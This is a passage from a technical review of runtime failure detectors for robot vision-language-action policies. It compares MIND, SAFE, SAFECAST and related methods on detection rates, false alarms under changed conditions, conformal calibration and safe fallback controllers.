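The contributions also explain only the score, not why the policy failed. In another recorded failure, on a black-bowl task, the largest contribution (32%) came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but had turned off. MIND groups these features together without assigning them a concept. The decision to close the gripper contributed the second most, at 30%. The same concepts ranked highest in the other alarms on this set of tasks, so the ranking may not help much in telling one failure from another. The ranking is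 stable, though. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted the monitor on resampled data, the top concept typically stayed among the top three in 90% to 95% of the refits.

### When a failure begins

To measure delays, Ahmed and colleagues define the failure onset as the last time the robot drops the object or a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the step by which 90% of successful episodes had reached the first stage of the task that the failed episode never reaches.

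Suppose 90% of successful episodes grasp the bowl by step 60. If the gripper closes on empty air at step 40 and the robot never grasps the bowl, the onset is still step 60. An alarm at step 50 then counts as ten steps early, although it came ten steps after the mistake. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* doesn't need these stages, because its training places the onset where the detector's score rises most sharply.

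Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on π0.5 in simulation, moving and rotating the objects so that about 30% of attempts failed. They compared it with a dense monitor, which applies the same method to the full activations instead of named features. MIND caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 95% and 6% for the dense monitor. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, so these differences amount to about three failures and two false alarms. The monitors differed more in timing, as the median alarm came 10 steps after onset for MIND and 25 steps after for the dense monitor.

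The physical robot in the same study runs at 20 steps per second, and at that speed 10 steps take half a second. That could be soon enough to stop a robot that has missed its grasp. But if the onset is a drop, the object has already left the gripper, so the lead time is negative.

On OpenVLA, the dense monitor raised alarms sooner than MIND on two of three sets of tasks, but 29% to 38% of its alarms came before the onset, compared with 7% to 21% for the version of MIND that combines three scores. Ahmed and colleagues count this in MIND's favour because an alarm before the onset may reflect a difference between the episodes, such as their starting positions, rather than a mistake. The same may be true of SAFE's alarms after the first step.

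The dense monitor raised false alarms in only 2% to 7% of successful episodes, so these early alarms are not just noise. Real mistakes made before the deadline may have triggered some of them. Comparing failed and successful episodes with the same task and starting position would help show how many of the alarms are due to the setting.

### Comparison with elapsed time

Failed episodes last longer than successful ones, so Ahmed and colleagues checked whether MIND was simply responding to length. They compared it with a rule that raises an alarm once an episode has lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones. Delays are the median number of steps after onset, and false alarm rates are per successful episode.

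| Policy and tasks | Dense: AUROC | Dense: false alarms | MIND: AUROC | MIND: false alarms | MIND: delay | Time rule: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 2% | 1.00 | 3% | 17 | 49 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 7% | 0.89 | 5% | 28 | 148 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 7% | 0.92 | 5% | 25 | 69 |
| π0.5, four tasks | 0.988 | 6% | 0.991 | 3% | 10 | 158 |

MIND raises its alarms much earlier, so it does more than measure how long an episode has lasted. A harder control would be a rule that raises an alarm if the robot has not grasped the object by the usual time. This rule would fire close to the onset almost by definition, and it might need only a gripper sensor.

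The AUROCs are less convincing than the delays. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated failures from successes on LIBERO-Spatial with an AUROC of 1.000 using only the number of times the policy had planned. A detector that adds noise to the policy's activations and measures how much the actions change also reached 1.000 over whole episodes. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when they scored only the first five plans of each episode, although this test had only 14 failures. In a harder version with 51 failures, they removed the effect of episode length by comparing only episodes that were still running. The detector was at chance early on and reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79 from about the twelfth plan.

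To control for episode length, Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames of episodes from a third policy, LingBot-VLA. MIND's AUROC was 0.58 for lifting a pot, compared with 0.60 for the dense monitor, and 0.72 for pressing a bell, compared with 0.63. Most of the failures with the pot happened after the scored frames, so no monitor could have detected them. OpenVLA's failed episodes ran to the step limit, and Ahmed and colleagues scored them in full, so length probably raised both monitors' AUROCs on that policy.

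Removing the running averages and the switching rate lowered MIND's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on the Goal tasks. The drop fits the bowl example, in which the main evidence is that a grasp has been missing for a while. Some of the gain from these features could also come from episode length, because averages over many frames have more time to drift in long episodes.

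### On a physical robot

Ahmed and colleagues also tested MIND on a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, controlled by a fine-tuned π0.5. In one task the robot puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and in the other it stacks two cups inside a third. It failed 11 of 19 attempts at the stove task and 14 of 22 at the cup task.

The main monitors were not reliably better than chance. On the stove task, MIND's AUROC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.95) and the dense monitor's was 0.74 (0.45 to 0.93). On the cups, MIND reached 0.60 and the dense monitor 0.61.

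The best of several other versions, all specified before any fitting, averages three scores. It reached 0.84 on the stove task, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm in 8 successes. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%, and the true false alarm rate could be as high as 53%. Picking the best version after seeing the results also makes these figures somewhat optimistic. On the cups, the best version caught 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm, but missed all four attempts that failed on the first cup.

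Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of its frames show the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. To check whether the small number of attempts was the problem, they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts, and the AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. But the OpenVLA failures ran to the step limit, so their length may have kept the AUROC high even in the smaller sample.

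The best stove monitor raised its alarms roughly when the failures began, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. If a lid has just slipped, this might leave time to stop the arm but probably not to catch the lid.

### How often the diagnosis was right

The language model that writes the note receives the instruction, the times when each named concept was on, what a successful episode would normally show by that point, and the concepts behind the alarm, but not the camera images. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of its answers about the grasp, the hold, the placement and the motion matched this record, and it correctly called 11 of 12 successful attempts normal.

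It was much worse at naming the type of failure. The table compares it with a fixed rule that reads the same record.

| Setting | Language model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulation | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, real stove task | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Across all 48 OpenVLA failures, the language model was right on 15 and the rule on 16. The language model's input included the rule's answer, which it usually kept, so the two columns are not independent. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the record lacks the concepts needed to tell the types of failure apart. If so, a better language model probably wouldn't help much.

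For the stove task, the table uses a shortened record with only the best feature for each concept. With the full record, the model was right only once in eight. Its main mistake was confusing a lid the robot never grasped with one it grasped but failed to place, because features for holding the lid activated briefly even when the hand was empty. On the cups, the model named the right failure in 4 of 10 cases, but it called at most 2 of the 8 successful attempts normal. An operator relying on these notes would often look for the wrong fault, or for a fault in a successful run.

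## SAFECAST and false alarms when conditions change

SAFE, VLA-FAIL and MIND set their alarm thresholds from successful runs in known conditions. But operators need alarms most in unfamiliar conditions, where new runs may not be exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which describes another detector for VLAs, therefore limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions.

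The guarantee still holds under some changes. A robot may start to fail more often while its successful runs look the same as before, which *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) calls label shift. The false alarm rate then stays the same, because the calibration uses only successes. The guarantee breaks when the successful runs themselves change, for instance when the robot still does its job on a cluttered table but the clutter raises its scores.

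### How a shift changes the error rates

Suppose each run's highest score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for successes and on 2.5 for failures. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of successes and 80% of failures. Now suppose new conditions move all the scores up or down by 1, while the threshold stays the same.

| Conditions | False alarms per successful run | Failures detected | AUROC |
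|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All scores 1 higher | 26% | 97% | 0.96 |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.4% | 44% | 0.96 |

The upward shift raises false alarms to five times the calibrated rate. The downward shift is harder to notice because the operator sees almost no false alarms, but the detector misses more than half of the failures instead of a fifth. The AUROC is the same in all three rows because moving every score equally doesn't change their ranking, so readers can't detect either problem from AUROC alone.

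According to a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), the error rate rises by at most ρ if the new distribution is within a total variation distance of ρ from the old one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, ρ is 0.38, so the theorem allows a false alarm rate of up to 43%, and the actual rate is 26%. But to estimate ρ, an operator would need successful runs from the new conditions, and could use those runs to set a new threshold instead.

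Shifts of this size occur in real detectors. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) trained a SAFE-style probe on OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, and chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of successful validation runs. On held-out tasks, the same threshold gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs.

Thresholds that change during the run are also less reliable when clutter slows the robot, because the detector then compares the current score with the normal score for a later stage of the task. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty* uses a constant threshold for this reason.

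### Adding perturbed runs to training and calibration

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (August 2026) tried to make the runs used to train and calibrate a SAFE-style probe more like the runs it would later be used on. They altered familiar tasks, had the policy attempt the altered versions and labeled each new run as a success or a failure. In LIBERO, they placed extra objects on the table and had ChatGPT reword the instructions. For a real Franka arm, they added clutter, new objects and different backgrounds, and used reworded instructions, some of which contained negations.

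The experiments compared plain SAFE with three variants, which add the altered runs to the probe's training, to the calibration, or to both. SAFECAST is the variant that adds them to both. The altered runs raised the number of successful calibration runs from 45 to 98 for π0 in simulation, but only from 14 to 23 for π0 on the arm.

The simulated tests used 2,406 runs per policy from LIBERO-Plus, whose changes include more than extra objects and rewording. The tests on the arm included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives averages over nine calibration targets, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9, and 30 repetitions. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that predicts failure for every run.

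| Test | Area, SAFE | Area, SAFECAST | F1, SAFE | F1, SAFECAST | F1, always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, Franka arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every row. The largest gain in area was for OpenVLA, from 0.59 to 0.80, but with a p-value of 0.026, it is the only one of the four gains that is not significant after the paper's correction for twelve comparisons.

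Adding altered runs to training raised F1 more than adding them to calibration in all four tests. For π0 on the arm, F1 was 0.58 with altered runs only in training, 0.45 with them only in calibration and 0.54 with both. For π0-FAST, F1 was 0.81 with altered runs in training and 0.75 with them in calibration, although Rajaprakash and colleagues suggest that it benefits more from the calibration. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better score rather than a better-placed threshold.

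When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled runs with changed lighting, table surfaces and sentence structure, F1 was generally lower than with extra objects and simple rewording alone. An operator therefore can't count on covering future conditions by adding every alteration they can think of. The researchers acknowledge that detection may still get worse under alterations they did not include, and that their method does not restore exchangeability.

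### Why the areas are not ordinary AUROCs

The areas that the paper labels "ROC-AUC" cover only part of the ROC curve. Rajaprakash and colleagues calibrated one threshold for each α, plotted the detection rate against the false alarm rate at those thresholds, and measured the area under that stretch of the curve. An ordinary AUROC uses every possible threshold, so the false alarm rate runs from 0% to 100%. SAFE's 0.26 therefore does not mean that the detector was worse than chance. A detector that always fires gets an area of 0 in the paper's table, although its AUROC is 0.5.

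The area therefore depends on how wide a range of false alarm rates the thresholds cover. Suppose a detector catches every failure at every threshold, and its false alarm rate runs from 13% to 58%. Its area is 0.45. A second detector that also catches every failure, but has a false alarm rate that runs only from 13% to 30%, is clearly better, yet its area is only 0.17.

### The rule that always predicts failure

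F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real, with the detection rate *D*:

F1 = 2PD / (P + D).

About 58% of π0's test runs on the arm failed. Always predicting failure would catch all of them with 58% precision, giving an F1 of 0.73. SAFE averaged 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, and even at its best threshold SAFECAST reached only 0.67. Training the probe in simulation and calibrating it with altered runs from the arm gave 0.52, compared with 0.48 when all the data came from the arm. Simulated runs might therefore replace some real failures in the training data, but this version also scored well below the 0.73 from always predicting failure.

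An operator still shouldn't stop every run, as the constant rule would, because the robot would then never finish a task. The main advantage of a real detector over that rule is that it leaves successful runs alone, and F1 doesn't count those runs. When most test runs fail, F1 mostly rewards frequent alarms. The result shows that SAFE and SAFECAST missed many failures on the arm at most of the thresholds, and that their F1 scores are no evidence that either would be useful there. The high F1 scores on OpenVLA in simulation are also less impressive than they look, because 71% of its runs failed, so the constant rule already gets 0.83.

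### False alarm rates at stated thresholds

Rajaprakash and colleagues do not list false alarm rates, but their other figures imply the rates for π0 in simulation. Of the 2,406 runs, 860 failed, and they report that the probes caught essentially all of these failures at every α. F1 is therefore about 1,720 / (1,720 + number of false alarms). At α = 0.05, SAFE's F1 was 0.845, which implies about 315 false alarms among the 1,546 successful runs, or 20%.

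| Target (α) | SAFE, false alarms per successful run | SAFECAST, false alarms per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% |
| 90% | 59% | 58% |

The published areas support this calculation. Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, the false alarm rate rises by 33 percentage points for SAFE and 45 for SAFECAST, matching their areas of 0.33 and 0.45. SAFECAST's area is larger here almost entirely because it has fewer false alarms at the strict end.

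SAFECAST halves the false alarms at the strict targets, but at a 5% target its false alarm rate is still twice the target. At loose targets, both detectors stay below the target rate. The new conditions therefore seem to have given a minority of successful runs very high scores, rather than simply raising all the scores as in the invented example.

The perfect detection rate may partly be due to failed runs lasting longer in LIBERO. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a detector using only elapsed time would catch every failure on LIBERO-Spatial, with false alarms in 10% of successful runs. *SAFE* avoids this problem in its LIBERO AUROCs by scoring each task's runs only up to the length of the shortest one.

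For π0 on the arm, the main problem was missed failures rather than false alarms. At α = 0.05, SAFE's F1 of 0.15 implies that it caught only about 8% to 14% of the failures, and SAFECAST's F1 of 0.24 implies 14% to 24%. Either the thresholds were too high for the new conditions, as in the downward shift, or the probe could not recognise these failures. SAFE also had only 14 successful calibration runs, and a 5% target needs at least 19, so it had no valid guarantee at that target even in familiar conditions.

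False alarm rates also depend on whether brief alarms count. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on their OpenVLA runs in altered conditions. Even with a moved camera, the hardest of their seven alterations, 22.5% of runs succeeded. At action 60, the detector was flagging 12.5% of the runs that would succeed. But it had flagged 50.7% of them at some point by then, so a robot that stopped at the first alarm would have interrupted about half of these runs.

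### When failures are rare

In tests of detectors, often a third or more of the runs fail. A robot in regular use may fail far less often, which would make each alarm less likely to be correct. Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of failures but also raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches 9 of the 10 failures and raises 99 false alarms among the 990 successes. Only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

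In general, with a failure rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of real alarms is

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The share of SAFECAST's alarms that are correct depends heavily on *p*, the share of runs that fail. In simulated runs of π0 at α = 0.05, 36% of runs failed and about 84% of alarms were correct. If only 1% of runs failed, with the same detection and false alarm rates, about 9% of alarms would be correct.

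In the 1,000-run example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 successful runs to target that rate, several times as many as the experiments on the arm had, and those runs must resemble future ones.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on what it costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work this out for a robot that responds to every alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. Acting on the alarms saves time overall only if the false alarm rate is below

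f* = (p / (1 − p)) · (d · c · S / K),

where *c* is the cost of one step, *S* is the average number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early, and *K* is the net cost of a false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. They assume that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset.

One test of the formula used a simple monitor that fires when the gripper has not moved for a while. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs on altered LIBERO tasks, and the monitor caught 88% of these failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. The formula limited false alarms to 1.0% of successful runs, but the monitor raised them in 7.3%. Even for an ideal detector that caught every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two policies tested. If 1% of runs failed, the simple monitor's limit would drop to about 0.08%, or one successful run in 1,300.

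These limits are based only on time, and every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time. If a failure can break something or hurt someone, many more false alarms are acceptable.

### Calibration that adapts to the change

Statisticians have developed several ways to calibrate under changing conditions. One is to reweight the calibration runs to match the mix of conditions expected in future. Suppose 9 of 99 successful calibration runs took place on cluttered tables and the other 90 on tidy ones, but half of future successful runs will be on cluttered tables. Counting each cluttered run 5.5 times and each tidy run 0.55 times gives the two groups equal total weight.

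*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out what this guarantee requires. Every kind of situation the robot will meet must occur in the calibration data, because no weight can make up for a missing one. The link between situation and outcome must also stay the same. A worn gripper breaks this condition because the table looks the same but the runs go differently. The guarantee is also exact only if the weights are exactly right, and in practice they have to be estimated. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove bounds on the true error rate with estimated weights, but the bounds depend on how wrong the weights are and how much the link between situation and outcome has changed.

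Large weights also increase the number of calibration runs needed. Conformal calibration reserves a share of the total weight for the new run because its score could be higher than all the others. In the example, a new cluttered run takes 5.3% of the weight, so no finite threshold can support a 5% target, although 99 runs would normally be more than enough. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that the reweighted guarantee, like the ordinary one, holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

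An operator who knows which conditions may occur, but not how often, can choose a threshold that is safe for the worst of them. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this approach on an image classifier with 26 known types of data. The worst-case method met its guarantee in all 100 test mixtures but was far too cautious. In a failure detector, that would mean a very high threshold and many missed failures. Two methods that adapt to the mixture also met the guarantee and were less cautious, but they still need calibration data from every condition.

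Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during use, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Jadhav and colleagues apply it to robots. After each successful run, their threshold *τ* changes by

0.05 × (A − 0.1),

where *A* is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the run and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one successful run in ten causes a false alarm.

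The threshold must be updated only after successful runs. When Jadhav and colleagues updated it after every run, correct alarms also raised it. False alarms fell to 0.5% of successful runs, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

The guarantee needs no assumption about how conditions change. After *N* successful runs, the false alarm rate so far is within 21/*N* of the 10% target. That is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak early on. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that guarantees for this family of methods apply to the average over the whole history. A monitor that raised no false alarms on nine days and interrupted every successful run on the tenth could still meet the target. As with ordinary conformal calibration, the guarantee does not cover missed failures.

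Jadhav and colleagues tested the method in simulation with dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn parts, changing the conditions every 60 runs without telling the monitor. Over whole test sequences, false alarms stayed at 8% to 9% of successful runs, compared with 8% to 23% for SAFE's fixed thresholds. But when the light and the objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In some of these tests more than three quarters of the runs failed, so the method had only about 14 successes per block of 60 runs to use in adjusting the threshold.

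A new threshold can't help if failures no longer score higher than successes under the new conditions. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refit the last layer of their probe after every run. They replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms, with unannounced switches to another task or version of the policy. After a switch, the unchanged probe had an AUROC of 0.54 within each task, close to chance, while the refitted probe had 0.66. They could not check false alarms on these recordings because they had only five calibration runs at a time.

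All of this works only if someone records whether each run succeeded and alarms don't stop the robot. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. The threshold rises only when a run succeeds despite an alarm, so it would never rise, but it would still fall after every successful run without an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues simulated stopped runs for the refitted layer, and losing those outcomes did little harm, but they did not simulate stopped runs for the threshold.

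## Switching to a safe fallback after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if something safer takes over in time. Once a situation turns dangerous, the detector needs time to raise the alarm, the system needs time to hand over control, and the fallback needs time to make the machine safe. The alarm is useful only if

t(detect) + t(switch) + t(fallback) < t(harm),

with all four times in seconds and t(harm) counted from the moment the danger begins. The lead time therefore has to be longer than the switch and the fallback together.

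### A time budget for a moving arm

Suppose a robot arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards an obstacle. The detector scores ten frames a second and raises an alarm after three high scores in a row. In the worst case, the danger begins just after a frame, so the third high score comes 0.3 seconds later. Computing the switch takes another 0.1 seconds, and by then the arm has travelled 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 metres at full speed. Braking at 2 m/s² takes 0.25 seconds and adds 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.06 metres. In total, the arm takes 0.65 seconds and about 0.26 metres to stop. It would hit an obstacle 0.20 metres away at full speed, just as braking began.

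The arm travels most of this distance before it starts to brake. Brakes that stopped it instantly would save 6 centimetres, and dropping one of the three frames would save 5. Halving the arm's speed would cut the total to about 12 centimetres.

Few of the alarm times in earlier sections fit into such a budget, because VLA-FAIL and ActProbe report theirs as fractions of a rollout, and many alarms from SAFE and MIND came only after the mistake.

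### When a fallback can still help

Haider and colleagues measured how much time a fallback needs to prevent a critical drop in their box-moving task. They replayed each episode that contained a drop and had the fallback take over one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until the drop no longer happened. The fallback stopped moving the arm.

In the table, "steps needed" is the average number of steps of warning this fallback required. The last two columns are for PEDM, the detector that predicts the next state. The counts in the "alarm in time" column follow from the published rates.

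| Change | Critical drops | Preventable | Steps needed | Alarm in time | False alarms per episode without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 13 | 51 | 98% |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 19 | 13 | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16 | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Stopping the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. Of the other 47, 41 involved the box that moves on its own. This box probably keeps sliding towards the edge of the table whether or not the arm moves, so stopping the arm would not help even with the earliest alarm, though a fallback that blocked the box might. PEDM's detection rate of 29% on this task therefore understates its performance, because it gave enough warning for 20 of the 27 preventable drops.

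With the heavy box, stopping the arm could have prevented every drop, but the detector, PEDM, warned early enough for only 13 of 30. The extra weight has little effect on the observations until the gripper lifts the box, and by then there may be fewer than 19 steps left.

A detector also catches only the kinds of unknown event it was designed for. Haider and colleagues list three causes of unknown events: the environment has changed since training, the policy never explored part of an unchanged environment, or the policy trained on the situation but didn't learn it properly. Their experiments cover only the first cause.

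They also compare several definitions of "unknown". Under the strictest, any state, transition or episode that did not occur in training is unknown. This permits strong guarantees, because engineers have already seen how the policy behaves in everything else, but it leaves the policy no room to generalise. Looser definitions measure how similar a situation is to the training data. The similarity can be between single states, whole trajectories or the processes that generate them, or it can be in physical parameters such as friction, the meaning of a scene, the expected reward or the task.

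A detector that compares single states gave enough warning for 11 of the 12 drops when the box started near the edge, an unusual position. But it gave enough warning for only 3 of the 30 drops with the heavy box, whose positions look normal.

### Planning the fallback before the alarm

A drone in mid-air can't simply switch off its motors after an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that has a safe fallback plan ready at every step. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

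At each step, the controller makes two plans. The normal plan pursues the task and relies on a neural network that estimates the machine's position from camera images. The fallback plan has to reach a state in which the machine can stay safe without the camera, such as standing on the ground. Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the alarm comes at the next step, the machine has already taken the first action of a working fallback plan and only has to continue it.

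Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that loses its camera-based position estimate. In one test, the estimate failed after 1.5 seconds, while the drone was trying to land. A controller without a fallback plan crashed, while theirs flew away safely. In another, the drone had to cross a road and could land safely on either side but not on the road itself. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure landed on the road. The one that planned ahead slowed down and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. Both tests assumed a perfect alarm, so they show the value of planning ahead but not how well any detector works.

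One simulation tested a real detector on an aircraft taxiing down a runway. The detector scores each camera image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it, so it uses the network's input rather than its internal activations. The network, which estimates the aircraft's position, had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In 20 example runs without a fallback, it began to rain and all 20 aircraft left the runway. With a fallback that brakes to a stop, and a threshold calibrated for a risk of at most 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway.

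Unlike the usual kind, this calibration uses runs in which the position estimate failed, so it limits missed alarms instead of false ones. For a risk of δ, it needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded faults, so at least 10 for a risk of 10% and 100 for 1%. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of weather stays the same.

This guarantee holds only if the alarm comes no later than the first step at which the estimate is off by more than a fixed bound, here 1.3 metres sideways or 7 degrees in heading. A designer can allow more time for the alarm by raising this bound, but the aircraft then has to be more cautious in normal operation.

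### Checking actions before the robot takes them

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, check each action before the robot carries it out. They train a world model to predict the effects of actions, then use it to compute a safety value for each state *z*:

V(z) = min { m(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

Here m(z) is the current safety margin, which is negative in a failure, and z′ is the predicted state after action *a*. V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now, but the best available action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. Then V(z) is −0.2, and the robot can no longer avoid failure even though it has not failed yet.

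The filter accepts the policy's action if the next state's value is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise, a separate fallback policy, trained to keep the value high, chooses the action. The value already accounts for the time the fallback needs, because it depends on whether the fallback can still succeed.

The filter depends on its world model's predictions, which can be wrong about situations missing from the training data. In a driving example, the training data contained no cars entering one forbidden area, and the model wrongly predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place. Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure too. This signal comes from the filter's world model rather than the policy's own activations, so the filter works with any policy, and even with a person steering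 the robot by remote control.

In the main simulation, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
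| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement prevented a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter. The last row uses a cruder measure of uncertainty that does not separate the model's ignorance from randomness in the task. It prevented another 2 failures per 100 runs but caused 20 more timeouts, and the robot succeeded less often than with no filter.

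The unfamiliar situations in this test came from gaps in the training data, not from changes in the environment. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in familiar conditions and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

### Correcting the policy's action

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) correct the policy's action instead of handing control to another policy. Their score combines measures of whether the target object is visible, recognisable and graspable. The recognisability part is an internal-feature score, based on the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current image-encoder output and its outputs during the demonstrations.

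A small network weights the three parts by task phase, since the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp. A second network predicts the lowest combined score that the policy will reach if it carries on. If the prediction is negative, the system changes the proposed action in small steps, each in the direction that raises the prediction, until the prediction is no longer negative. The policy then proposes the next action as usual.

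This rule can step in earlier than the filter from Seo and colleagues. It reacts when the policy is heading for failure, while their filter intervenes only when even the safest actions would barely avoid failure. Intervening later interferes less with the policy but leaves less room for delays or wrong predictions.

Ahmed and Begum tested two tasks, picking out a particular sweet and putting an object in a bowl, with 200 simulated and 50 real runs per condition. The policies succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs without the corrections and in 100% with them. Some of the baseline figures cannot be exact, since 25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5 runs, but the improvement is too large for this to matter.

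The average lead time was 8.2 steps, or 0.41 seconds, which would be too short for the arm in the earlier example. After the first high score, the arm needs 0.55 seconds to stop: 0.2 for two confirming frames, 0.1 for computation and 0.25 for braking. Without the confirming frames it needs 0.35 seconds, which is within the average lead time. Correcting an action is faster, because the calculation takes about 3 milliseconds, but the image-based scores refresh ten times a second and so can be 0.1 seconds out of date.

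The perfect success rate applies to disturbances within the range covered in training. The tests moved objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees, as did the roughly 500 simulated runs per task used to train the networks. Ahmed and Begum acknowledge that the predictions become unreliable outside this range. A truly novel situation could therefore produce both a wrong score and a wrong correction.

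A simpler safety classifier, tested for comparison, recognised unsafe steps with an AUROC of 0.987. But when the same correction method used this classifier, it made only 6.9% of the unsafe actions safe, as judged by a reference score. The classifier's output barely varied across the unsafe region, so it did not indicate which way to change an action.

### An accelerator controller with an untested switch

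Particle accelerators use magnets to keep a beam narrow, and a badly tuned magnet can send the beam into the wall of its pipe. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposes a hybrid controller for 22 such magnets. A learned policy sets their strengths in familiar conditions, and extremum seeking takes over in unfamiliar ones. Extremum seeking makes small changes to the settings and follows those that improve the measured beam quality, so it needs no model of the accelerator.

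The switch to extremum seeking depends on the shape of the beam. An autoencoder trained on 680,000 normal beam profiles compresses each new profile into three numbers. If their squared Mahalanobis distance from the distribution for normal profiles exceeds a threshold, extremum seeking takes over.

In the test, one magnet gradually moved by a metre along the beamline. The distance was about 2 to 4 for most normal profiles and rose to about 5 or 6 for the profiles with the largest shifts. The autoencoder never received the magnet's position, so its only evidence of the change was the beam's shape.

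That evidence is about the observations. The three numbers come from a separate network, so the result does not show that the policy's own activations would reveal the moved magnet, or that the distance indicates when the policy starts to choose bad settings. MDX applies a similar distance to a policy's features, but a distance that works on one set of features may not work on the other.

The separation may also be too small for a reliable switch. If the reported values are squared distances, as in the paper's formula, 17% of normal profiles would score above 5 and 11% above 6 under the assumed Gaussian distribution. A threshold in that range would often trigger the switch unnecessarily. Saxena and Scheinker report no false alarm rate and leave tests of the complete controller to future work, so nobody yet knows whether this switch would protect the beam.

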